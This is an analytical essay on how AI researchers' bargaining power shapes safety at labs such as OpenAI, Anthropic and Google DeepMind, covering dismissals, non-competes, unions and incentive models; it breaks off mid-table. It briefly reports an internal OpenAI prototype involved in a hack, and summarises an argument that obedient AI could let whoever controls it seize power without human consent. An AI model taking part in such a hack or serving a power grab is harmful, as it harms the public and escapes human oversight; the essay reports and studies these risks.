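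Marks, who said he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. He wrote that researchers cannot reliably make AI systems do what people intend and have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior." Executives at Anthropic and OpenAI have denied that safety and capability are inherently in conflict. They argue that more capable models usually follow users' intentions better, even if the consequences are worse when they fail to.

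Warnings from current staff matter for the competition argument because almost nobody outside a lab can observe an unreleased model, so customers cannot boycott it and recruits cannot ask for more pay because of it. Staff may be the only people who both know about the danger and can pressure the lab to address it.

A lab with doubts about a model could keep it internal, which would protect the public from misuse by customers. But Nolan reports that one of the models behind the Hugging Face hack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never meant to release. OpenAI deactivated it after the hack. A lab could also use an internal model to build a stronger one, and the public would know less about what the lab had.

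It is too early to say whether these doubts will change what the labs do. If a lab withheld a finished model to keep its researchers, and lost revenue by doing so, that would be much stronger evidence for the competition argument than anything OpenAI did over the state bills. But managers might also withhold a model because they feared a lawsuit or another hack.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

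The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization (cited in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

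OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that the dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information." It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It did not explain what the employees had shared.

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter on October 8. Korbak said OpenAI had told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, the independent evaluator the company had brought in to investigate the hack, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation" (quoted in ABC News, *OpenAI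 fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

These accounts may be compatible, because someone could share material with an evaluator for good reasons and still break a rule about confidential information. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot tell how serious the breach was, or whether OpenAI would have treated someone in another department the same way.

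If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are weak evidence about its tolerance for dissent, since most companies would dismiss people for a serious leak. If the researchers are right, OpenAI punished people for helping outsiders check its safety. Either way, the company was willing to lose three safety specialists whom other employers would probably want, so the investor's advice about retaining top researchers evidently did not protect everyone.

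The dismissals may also affect the people who stayed. The three wrote that OpenAI's communication about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak and operate" as they used to. Researchers who are no longer sure what they may tell METR will probably tell it less. Outsiders, including engineers at other labs who are thinking of joining OpenAI, would then learn less about the lab's conduct.

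OpenAI did seem to care what its remaining staff thought. It answered the letter with an internal memo as well as a public statement. It also had good reason to know that its employees could act together, because in November 2023 nearly all of them had threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman.

### Who elected the researchers?

The influence of AI researchers has annoyed some people in Washington. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led in driving policy. Others complained that AI companies switched between opposing and supporting proposals. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and citing an agreement it had recently signed with the president.

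A broader objection is that a few hundred unelected scientists, some of them extremely rich, can affect public policy because their employers are afraid of losing them. Most people affected by AI have no such leverage. Friedman made a similar complaint about executives who spend shareholders' money on social causes. Researchers may also misjudge what is good for the public, and many own shares whose value depends on the policies they are trying to influence.

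The employees' defenders can point out that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz are unelected too. If researchers kept quiet, executives and investors would have more influence over AI policy, and voters would not gain any. The $200,000 that OpenAI employees pledged to the Guardrails Alliance was less than 1 percent of what Brockman and his wife had already given to the other side.

Much of what the researchers want would also give elected governments more control. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier," argued that decisions about the pace of AI should be "made through democratic processes rather than left to individual labs." He added that the public first needs more information from the labs. A transparency law would help provide that information, and legislators can still reject such a law however many researchers support it.

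The lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws want much the same thing. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on the labs to work together on pacing development until the labs had made progress on safety.

This defense is convincing when researchers push a company to accept a law or disclose more about its models. It is weaker when they make it harder for a company to reach an agreement with an elected government, as they reportedly did during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. People who approve of the researchers' influence in that case may simply agree with them. If most researchers opposed regulation, their scarcity would give them just as much power over their employers.

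## Can competition for talent make a firm less careful?

Competition for scarce staff can make a firm less careful even if nobody there wants it to be. Bénabou and Tirole (2016) explain how in *Bonus Culture*. Firms competing for the most talented workers offer them large bonuses for results that are easy to measure. Those workers then put less effort into things that are hard to measure, such as avoiding risks.

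### How competition pushes bonuses too high

In the model, each worker divides effort between care, a, and measurable output, b (which stood for the bonus in the earlier model of effort). Care includes cooperating with colleagues, protecting the firm's long-term value and avoiding excessive risks. The firm can't measure care, so it can't pay for it, and workers take care only out of conscience. They earn a fixed wage plus a bonus of y per unit of output. Effort on either task makes the other more tiring, so a bigger bonus raises output and reduces care.

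Suppose a unit of care is worth 0.8 to the firm and 0.6 to the worker's conscience, and a unit of output is worth 1 to the firm. Suppose also that effort costs the worker a²/2 + b²/2 + ab/2. The worker then does best by choosing

a = (0.6 − y/2)/0.75

b = (y − 0.3)/0.75.

When the bonus goes up, each extra unit of output comes with half a unit less care, which costs the firm 0.4. The extra unit is therefore worth only 0.6 overall, and the best bonus is 0.6. At that bonus, the worker puts 0.4 into each task.

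Suppose that some workers are more able than others and produce about 0.13 more output with the same effort. Workers know how able they are, but employers do not. Firms that compete for able workers have to pay them the full value of what they produce. A bonus of 0.6 gives them 0.08 of the extra 0.13. If firms paid the rest through a higher fixed wage, ordinary workers would claim high ability to get it.

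Ordinary workers who pose as able find it harder to get a bonus than a fixed wage, because the bonus depends on what they produce. Firms therefore move able workers' pay from the fixed wage into the bonus until ordinary workers gain nothing by posing. In this example, the bonus has to rise to 0.8, and able workers' care falls by a third, from 0.4 to 0.27.

No firm can solve this problem alone. If one firm cut the bonus to 0.6 and raised the fixed wage to compensate, ordinary workers would apply for its best-paid jobs. If it cut the bonus without raising the wage, its able workers would leave. The large bonus also leaves each able worker 0.027 worse off than if employers could recognize ability.

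An employer with no rivals makes the opposite mistake and sets the bonus for the ordinary job too low. It wants to pay able workers as little as possible, but they can take the ordinary job and earn a larger bonus there than ordinary workers do. Lowering that bonus makes the ordinary job less attractive to them. The table shows the result if one worker in five is able.

| Competition for workers | Bonus, ordinary workers | Bonus, able workers | Care, ordinary workers | Care, able workers | Value lost per 1,000 workers |
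|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.575 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.3 |
| Best level | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Perfect | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 5.3 |

Bénabou and Tirole prove that as it becomes easier for workers to change employers, total welfare first rises and then falls. It rises because ordinary workers' bonuses approach the right level, and later falls because able workers' bonuses become too large.

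The losses in the table are small compared with the roughly 0.7 in value that each worker produces, but they cover only firms and their workers. If each unit of care also prevented 2 in harm to outsiders, perfect competition would add about 53 in harm to outsiders per 1,000 workers, ten times the loss to firms and their workers. The best level of competition would then also be lower, because more care would be worth some lost output.

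Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence from many fields, including medicine and scientific research, and some of the most direct comes from finance. After two rounds of deregulation increased competition among American banks, variable pay rose and fixed pay fell, as the model predicts. Sandy Weill, a former head of Citigroup, told the commission investigating the 2008 financial crisis that managers copied their rivals because they feared "the people are going to leave my place and go someplace else," and that managing risk became less important at many companies. Weill had an obvious reason to blame competition instead of his own decisions. There is also a 2013 survey of financial staff in the United States and Britain, though it measured only opinions about the effects of pay, in which 26 percent believed that their company's pay encouraged people to compromise their ethics or break the law.

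### Does the model fit AI labs?

The assumption that care is hard to measure fits AI labs well. A lab can see how much a researcher improved a model's test score, but it may never learn whether an extra month of safety checks prevented an accident.

It is less clear that researchers at a lab must trade care against output, since some executives deny that safety and capability conflict. If the same work improved both, competition for able researchers would do no harm in the model. But a researcher rushing to finish an AI system still has to choose between another experiment to improve it and another safety test.

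For the most famous researchers, the model's weakest assumption is probably that employers can't see how able someone is. If they can, competition in the model raises only the fixed wage and leaves the bonus at the right level. Meta's offers of hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025 went to people whose work other researchers already knew. The model fits lesser-known engineers better, especially those whose best work is secret.

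Shares also differ from bonuses in that they give the strongest incentives to a few senior people. An engineer with $2 million in shares who raises a lab's value by 0.01 percent gains $200, which is little reason to neglect safety. A chief scientist with $100 million in shares who raises it by 1 percent gains $1 million. Those incentives may favor care if an accident would ruin the company, but shareholders don't bear most of the harm to outsiders. A lab can also base new grants of shares on a yearly performance review, and those grants would work much like bonuses.

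In principle, a lab could hold back some of a researcher's pay for five years and cancel it if the model turned out to be dangerous. Bénabou and Tirole extend their model to firms that can measure care, but only roughly. Each firm would like to use more of this deferred pay, but none can do so unless its rivals do too. A legal cap on bonuses could solve the problem, unless firms found a more wasteful way to attract able people.

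The model's most important assumption here is that workers differ in ability but not in conscience. Bénabou and Tirole also consider the reverse, in which everyone is equally able but some people care more about doing the job properly. Competition then does no harm and bonuses are at the right level for everyone, whereas a single employer sets some bonuses too high. So competition may make labs less careful if they mainly bid for exceptional ability, but probably not if they mainly bid for conscientious people.

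### OpenAI's staff against its board

Workers can also use their bargaining power against people who are trying to restrain the company. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to investors. Helen Toner, a director, later testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and also a director, had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying."

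By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the remaining directors resigned and reinstated Altman, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt over Sam Altman’s ousting* (2023). The letter said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Gulf News reported that the signatories included Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had first chosen to replace him.

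The board held out at first, but Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. McCauley, another of the directors who had dismissed him, resigned after his return. Microsoft and other investors had also pressed for Altman's return, so the staff did not win alone. But investors could not have moved OpenAI's researchers to Microsoft without the researchers' consent.

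The employees had a lot of money at stake. They were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors, led by Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) called the sale "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. A typical pay package included about $2 million in shares over four years, according to Best of AI. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake" (quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*).

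According to Wccftech, Business Insider also reported that the threat to join Microsoft was largely a bluff and that some people felt pressure to sign. But the board could not safely ignore the threat, because if employees did leave, it would be running a lab with almost no staff.

Other evidence suggests that employees were defending the organization and its mission. Sutskever testified that he signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The board had not clearly explained why it dismissed Altman, so employees had little reason to trust its judgment. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who refused to sign, also thought the board should resign. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he objected that the letter did not ask for an independent board to replace it.

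Whether saving the company also saved the mission depends on what the mission required. This question came up again in 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI presented testimony that its leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Another witness, Campbell, accepted that commercial products needed a lot of computing power but said this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission," The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. An employee who agreed with the leaders would have had more reason to sign the letter for the sake of the mission than one who agreed with Campbell.

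We can't tell from the signatures how many people signed for each reason. Signing was in nearly everyone's financial interest, and anyone who wanted to keep working with their colleagues also had a reason to sign. A better test would be a choice that protected the mission but made the employees' shares worthless.

Whatever their motives, OpenAI's employees overruled the body responsible for restraining the company. The board had objected to a lack of honesty and oversight, not to a particular dangerous model, so the case does not show that the board's defeat made OpenAI's products less safe. But any later board would have to expect the same threat if it dismissed a chief executive the staff supported.

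### Do idealists speed up the race?

A lab with a reputation for safety attracts talented idealists, and many of them help it build more powerful models. If those models are dangerous, a sincere concern for safety may increase the danger. Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic employee, made this argument to his old colleagues in late 2026.

Zarkesh (2026) writes in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that he joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training Claude to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. He left after nearly two years, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

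Zarkesh believes that Anthropic selects altruistic people and that Amodei cares deeply about the world, but he argues that this makes racing easier to justify. If employees think their lab will do more good than its rivals, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which makes it easier to justify safety compromises that help it stay there.

Zarkesh describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether to work on making models more capable at all. It then planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to see progress toward AI that can improve itself as desirable. He says it also dropped a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

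Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has accelerated AI development by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and producing models that Chinese developers learn from. He also thinks its distrust of competitors has made cooperation harder. Anthropic's employees have an incentive to keep distrusting OpenAI, because trusting it more would make their own speed harder to justify. Zarkesh writes that he did not fully recognize this kind of motivated reasoning in himself until he left.

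Jacob Coxon described the same reasoning among Anthropic's staff. But both men left the company, and people who stay may have better answers than their former colleagues acknowledge. Zarkesh also doesn't estimate how much Anthropic has sped up the race.

The answer depends partly on what these idealists would otherwise have done. Suppose the more careful of two labs attracts 200 extra researchers because of its reputation, and that 50 of them would otherwise have joined the other lab and 150 would have worked outside the industry. The careful lab then gains 200 researchers and its rival loses 50. If danger grows in proportion to the number of researchers, this reduces the total danger only if each researcher at the careful lab creates less than a quarter as much as one at the rival. If 150 would have joined the rival, that threshold rises to three quarters.

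Some people at Anthropic fit each description. Jan Leike came from OpenAI, and Joe Carlsmith came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that his new job was to help design Claude's character. That work may make Claude safer, but it could also make it more popular. Finding out how typical either man is would require a survey of recruits' other options.

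### Does a careful lab raise standards for all?

Anthropic's main reply is that a careful lab at the frontier improves its rivals too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and argues that safety advances by leading developers eventually spread to other companies, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* (IT之家, 2026).

The best evidence for this is that the labs' safety policies are similar. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. But governments were asking labs for such policies at the time, so the other two might have written theirs anyway. And if Zarkesh is right about the dropped commitment to pause, competition later weakened Anthropic's policy.

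Anthropic has also made sacrifices that it could have avoided. Zarkesh credits it with giving outside evaluators a place inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving many researchers from capabilities to safety. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits it with taking bold stands that required substantial sacrifices, but in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he still considers its safety culture inadequate and argues that a company can be both the best available and "insufficient to meet the moment."

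A lab can lead by example only if its rivals are willing to follow. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has weakened its influence by alienating other labs, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026). He points out that OpenAI recently published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well they predict text. Labs usually guard these figures, but sharing them could help labs agree on how fast to advance. OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same.

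Zarkesh calls the disclosure an olive branch, but he admits that OpenAI may simply prefer a pacing agreement based on this measure. If the gesture was sincere, Anthropic was not the only lab willing to go first, which weakens the case for doing whatever it takes to keep Anthropic ahead.

The evidence for a race to the top mostly concerns firms' policies and procedures, while the evidence against it concerns how fast they develop models. A rival could copy Anthropic's safety policy and still train its next model sooner because Anthropic is close behind. The outcome depends on whether safeguards improve faster than models become dangerous, which nobody has measured.

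### When a mission is only advertised

The argument so far depends on the assumption that the lab claiming to be careful actually is. But any firm can say it cares about safety. Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it takes no money or effort to make and binds nobody.

Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees, and each would accept $20,000 less a year to work for a careful employer. The lab saves $100 million a year if it convinces them that it is careful. A careless lab would publish a statement of values to get those savings, but it would not turn down a contract worth $200 million a year. Turning down such a contract would therefore give recruits much stronger evidence that a lab is careful than publishing a statement would.

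Refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic enough to give recruits evidence of its views on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they can learn little from the refusal about how cautiously Anthropic will train its next model.

A mission can attract applicants before they have seen how the firm behaves, so a dishonest firm could advertise one too. *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, by Hedblom, Hickman and List, describes a field experiment with more than 1,100 job-seekers in which advertising the work as socially oriented changed who applied.

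We might expect workers who discover they were deceived about a firm's mission to work less hard or leave. The Besley–Ghatak model of effort predicts such a loss, since staff who no longer believe in the mission lose their satisfaction in the work. But there is some evidence that a good cause can make people behave worse even if nobody has deceived them.

In a field experiment reported in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 1,500 people. When the employer introduced a social responsibility program, the share of workers who shirked their main duties rose by 24 percent. An increase of that size would take the share from 25 workers in 100 to about 31. An earlier version of the study, with more than 3,000 workers, put the increase at 20 percent. The workers did short online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk, according to Chicago Booth.

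List and Momeni attribute the shirking to "moral licensing," in which people who feel they have done something good allow themselves to do something bad. At a lab with a reputation for safety, an engineer might similarly feel entitled to skip a tedious check. This is speculative, because an online worker doing a short job has much less reason to care about the employer than an engineer who chose a lab for its mission.

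By contrast, Burbano and Chiles (2018), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Employee Misconduct*, found that full-time American workers said they were less likely to lie to an employer with a social responsibility program. They seemed to feel worse about behaving badly toward an employer that was doing good. This part of the research measured stated intentions, which may differ from behavior.

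Neither finding covers workers who discover that their employer's mission was false. If they respond only by leaving, a false mission can still be profitable. A lab that pays 1,000 people $20,000 a year less because they believe in its mission, and keeps them for two years, saves $40 million. The deception loses the lab money only if replacing those workers, plus their weaker effort after they find out, costs more than that.

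## What makes workers' leverage stronger or weaker?

A researcher who discovers that an employer's mission was false can punish the employer by leaving, but leaving is easier in some places than in others. An engineer at Google in California who dislikes its military work can join a rival the next day, while a colleague at Google DeepMind in London may have to wait a year.

### How easily can people leave?

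A non-compete clause stops employees from joining a rival for some time after they quit. California has refused to enforce most such clauses since 1872. English courts will enforce one if it goes no further than the employer's legitimate interests require. Nolan reports that DeepMind has held some AI researchers to clauses lasting six to twelve months, while paying them their normal salaries to do no work. The clauses particularly affect people on key projects such as Gemini, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends the clauses as standard.

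Even a year's paid leave can set a researcher back, because their knowledge can go out of date quickly. METR estimates that the length of task AI can reliably complete on its own has been doubling about every four months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At that rate, AI systems would be able to handle tasks eight times as long by the time the researcher returned.

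Non-competes block moves to rivals, which matter most to the competition argument because only they help a more careful lab catch up. A researcher who leaves DeepMind for a university or a charity is probably not joining a competitor, so the clause may not apply. The clause also costs DeepMind money. If it keeps a researcher on $1 million a year out of the market for a year, it pays $1 million and gets no work in return.

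There is good evidence that non-compete clauses make people less likely to change employers. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently because its legislators had unintentionally repealed an old ban. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2009) found that the state's inventors then changed employers less often than inventors in states that still refused to enforce the clauses. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialties, which many AI researchers have. At DeepMind, though, the clauses seem to delay departures more than prevent them, since a quarter of the people in Zeki's data who left over a 12-month period went to Anthropic.

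Shares also give people a reason to stay with an employer. A typical grant vests over four years, so the employee earns it gradually and loses the unearned part by leaving. Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $2 million, and their value triples in the first year. The engineer has earned $1.5 million and would give up $4.5 million by resigning. A rival lab can replace that sum with its own shares, but a nonprofit can't. Vesting therefore discourages people from leaving the industry more than from switching labs.

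Work visas have a similar effect. Someone on an H-1B, the main US visa for skilled workers, can change jobs once the new employer files the paperwork. One who quits without a new job generally has 60 days to find a sponsor, switch to another visa or leave the country. Britain also usually gives skilled workers about 60 days. A foreign researcher can therefore move between rich labs fairly easily, but takes a much bigger risk than a citizen by resigning in protest.

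Removing all these obstacles would not necessarily make labs more careful. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, when workers can change jobs more easily, firms also bid harder for the able ones, which can lead those workers to neglect care.

### What can workers find out, and what can they say?

Engineers choosing between labs rely heavily on what former employees tell them. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, thought he was giving up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. After the news site Vox revealed the terms, OpenAI said it had never taken back these shares from anyone and never would. It also released most former employees from the promise.

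DeepMind's British contracts contained a similar promise until late 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned on October 20 over Google's military work and criticized the company publicly despite the clause. She had been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different," she told Breese (*The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, 2026).

Other employees then checked their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the clause. One told The Washington Post that even "if it's not enforceable," its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*). Such a clause can deter employees from speaking without any lawsuit, because even a 2 percent chance of a $5 million legal bill is an expected cost of $100,000.

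Google gave way quickly. In early November an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees. Google had also dropped the restriction on former employees from new hires' contracts but left existing contracts unchanged, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by December Google was considering amending those too.

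A company worried about recruitment would start with future hires, so the order of these changes fits the competition argument. But new contracts are also easier to change than old ones, and Google was getting bad publicity at the time. The concession was small compared with giving up a military contract.

Whistleblower laws give employees some protection, but mostly for reporting illegal or very dangerous conduct to the authorities:

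- **California.** SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of frontier AI developers whose work involves managing serious safety risks. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.
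- **European Union.** Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act. They protect former employees and job applicants as well as current staff, and a contract cannot waive them. If a company punishes someone who made a report, it has to prove that it had another reason. The rules protect going public only in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

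British law protects some disclosures in the public interest, even after a worker has left, but it leaves much criticism unprotected (Radar Digital, *Google DeepMind*, 2026).

None of these laws does much for an engineer who thinks a lawful military contract is immoral. SB 53 might not protect someone who took a concern to METR, the evaluator involved in the OpenAI dismissals, because METR is a private organization. Whistleblower laws may help regulators restrain a lab, but other workers can't use a report that stays confidential to decide which employer to avoid.

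### Why does one resignation achieve so little?

Suppose a contract earns a company $20 million a year in profit, and each engineer who resigns over it costs $300,000 to replace. The contract becomes unprofitable if 67 engineers resign over it in a year. An engineer who resigns alone gives up a job without changing the outcome, so each may wait for the others, even if 100 of them would gladly resign together.

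The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) that one person's decision can determine how many others in a group act. Suppose that, of 100 engineers, one will resign regardless, a second will resign once one person has left, a third once two have left, and so on. All 100 will leave. If the second engineer decides to wait for two departures instead of one, only the first will leave, although opinion in the company is almost unchanged.

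A manager who has seen a handful of resignations can't tell whether more will follow, which helps explain how a dozen departures could have worried Google in 2018. The risk of more resignations is greater when the person leaving is famous, since Axios reports that one major departure from an AI lab can set off others.

Employees can avoid the risk of resigning alone by making a conditional threat. If 67 engineers each promised to leave only if all the others did, none would lose a job unless the group was large enough to matter. If the company believed them, it would drop the contract and nobody would have to leave. OpenAI's staff made a similar threat in 2023, when they said they would follow Altman to Microsoft, though they had little to lose because Microsoft had promised them jobs.

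Alex Turner had no such group supporting him when he resigned from DeepMind over its Pentagon contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he cannot say "I defied and then I won."

Most open letters by AI workers are weaker than the one at OpenAI because the signatories do not promise to do anything if the company refuses. These letters still let employees find out how many colleagues agree with them, which may persuade people who did not want to act alone. However, a letter with few signatures can show managers that they have little to fear.

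### What would a union change?

A union can organize a strike, which puts pressure on an employer without anyone having to quit. The workers who object stay at the company and can strike again. If they resigned instead, the remaining employees would be those who objected least.

Unions also change which workers have influence. Freeman and Medoff argued in *What Do Unions Do?* (1984) that a competitive labor market responds to the marginal worker, while a union responds to its typical member. If 600 of a lab's 1,000 researchers object to a contract, but the lab can easily hire people who do not, the objection has little effect on wages, though it could still win a union vote. But a union whose typical member does not care about the contract has no reason to fight it, even if a few scarce researchers object strongly.

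DeepMind staff in London are trying to win union recognition, partly over military work. In May 2026, employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union voted by 98 percent to seek recognition, according to the union's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). They wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, and to restore its promise not to build weapons or surveillance tools, according to Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*.

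Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through ACAS, a public body that helps settle workplace disputes. One union official said management treated the talks as a box-ticking exercise, while Google said it had acted in good faith. On November 12 the Communication Workers Union and another union, Unite, asked a government committee to order a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). If the unions win, Google will have to negotiate with them as representatives of 1,000 to 1,200 employees.

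The organizers want a right to refuse projects for ethical reasons, such as work on technology that lets armies automate killing, but Google might not have to negotiate over this. Steinhorn reports that management considers only matters such as hours and holiday pay open to negotiation. British law largely supports management. When the government committee imposes recognition, the employer has to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays, unless it agrees to discuss more. So even if the union won the ballot, it would need another way to make Google discuss its contracts.

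DeepMind's researchers are hard to replace, so fear of resignations may give the company a reason to negotiate over more than the law requires. Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind's managers worry a lot about losing people and have made no layoffs in years. But her article relies on Liguori and other supporters of the union, who want colleagues to believe they have leverage.

Other Google employees seem to be in a weaker position. In July, 4,500 of them signed a petition for protection against layoffs, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026). That is more than four times as many as had signed the letter against classified military work by a week after the deal. A union that covered the whole company would probably put job security first, and might accept a military contract in exchange.

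Unions are still rare in this line of work. In the United States, 3.7 percent of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to one, compared with about 10 percent of workers in other fields, according to official figures cited by Steinhorn. New laws may make organizing easier in Britain. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its offices there after unions gained a legal right to enter workplaces.

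### What if every lab behaves alike?

Unions and protest letters don't give dissatisfied researchers a better lab to join. If every lab accepts the same kind of military contract, researchers who object can only put up with it or leave the industry.

A lab that is more careful about one issue may not satisfy workers who care about another. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that AI workers in the United States worry more about AI destroying humanity than about military contracts. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms would mean little to a researcher who mainly wanted the company to stop racing its rivals.

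Joint standards could let every lab act with restraint without losing business to a less scrupulous competitor. But they could also remove workers' leverage, which depends on having a more careful lab to join. Suppose three labs spend 5, 10 and 20 percent of their computing power on safety. A rule requiring at least 10 percent raises the average from 11.7 to 13.3 percent, and researchers can still move to the lab that spends 20 percent. If all three labs treat 10 percent as enough, the average falls to 10 percent and researchers no longer have a more careful lab to join.

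A shared minimum is therefore better than a shared norm, at least for workers who want to reward the most careful lab. An agreement that all labs should pause is different, because it works only if every lab complies. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has said it would be good for the world to have the option of a verifiable pause. Researchers could help with verification, since they would be among the first to notice if their own lab was secretly breaking the agreement, but they would need protection for reporting it.

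Companies can also weaken workers' leverage by agreeing not to recruit from one another. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Google, Apple, Intel and three other companies of doing this. Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their employees. If AI labs made a similar deal while negotiating over safety, researchers would find it harder to leave a careless lab for a careful one.

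### Can a lab replace its researchers with AI?

Researchers have this leverage only while labs need them. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains why that need might end. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and other workers to cooperate, and enough refusals could defeat the attempt. Advanced AI could do their jobs, and whoever controlled it could make it obedient, so leaders would no longer need those people's consent.

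The argument is mainly about countries, but it also applies to a lab. If AI can do the research, managers lose nothing when a researcher resigns, strikes or refuses a project. A lab with few human staff would also have fewer people who could notice and report misconduct.

AI already does much of the work at Anthropic. The Next Web reports that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code, while The Decoder reports more than 90 percent. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that by August 2026 Anthropic was also using its most capable models extensively for research.

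AI can write most of a company's code without replacing most of its researchers. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, the median respondent thought AI had roughly quadrupled their output, according to gentic.news. Yet in August the company did not believe its research was moving even twice as fast as it would without AI, Benzinga reports. Both could be true. If coding takes half the time on a project and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast, because people still have to do the other half.

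Much of that other half is deciding what to work on and when to give up on an idea, which researchers call taste. AI is getting better at this too. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real projects. Claude did so 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

However, choosing one good step is easier than inventing a new method, and gentic.news reports that Anthropic regards taste and judgment as a human advantage for now. A harder test would give an AI model a problem that researchers had recently solved, without their solution, and measure how much of their improvement it achieved. A lab could safely let its most inventive people go only if AI did well on such a test.

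Some researchers doubt that their advantage will last, and told Axios that their expertise will command such high pay for only a short time longer. DeepMind's organizers give the same reason for forming a union now, before the company can claim that AI could replace them.

Before that happens, a few researchers may become more powerful than ever. According to gentic.news, Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one where people still set the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. If a lab produces $10 billion of value a year and everyone it needs contributes equally, each person accounts for $1 million of that value in a staff of 10,000 and $100 million in a staff of 100.

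| Who does the work | People the lab needs | Value lost each year if 20 leave |
|---|---|---|
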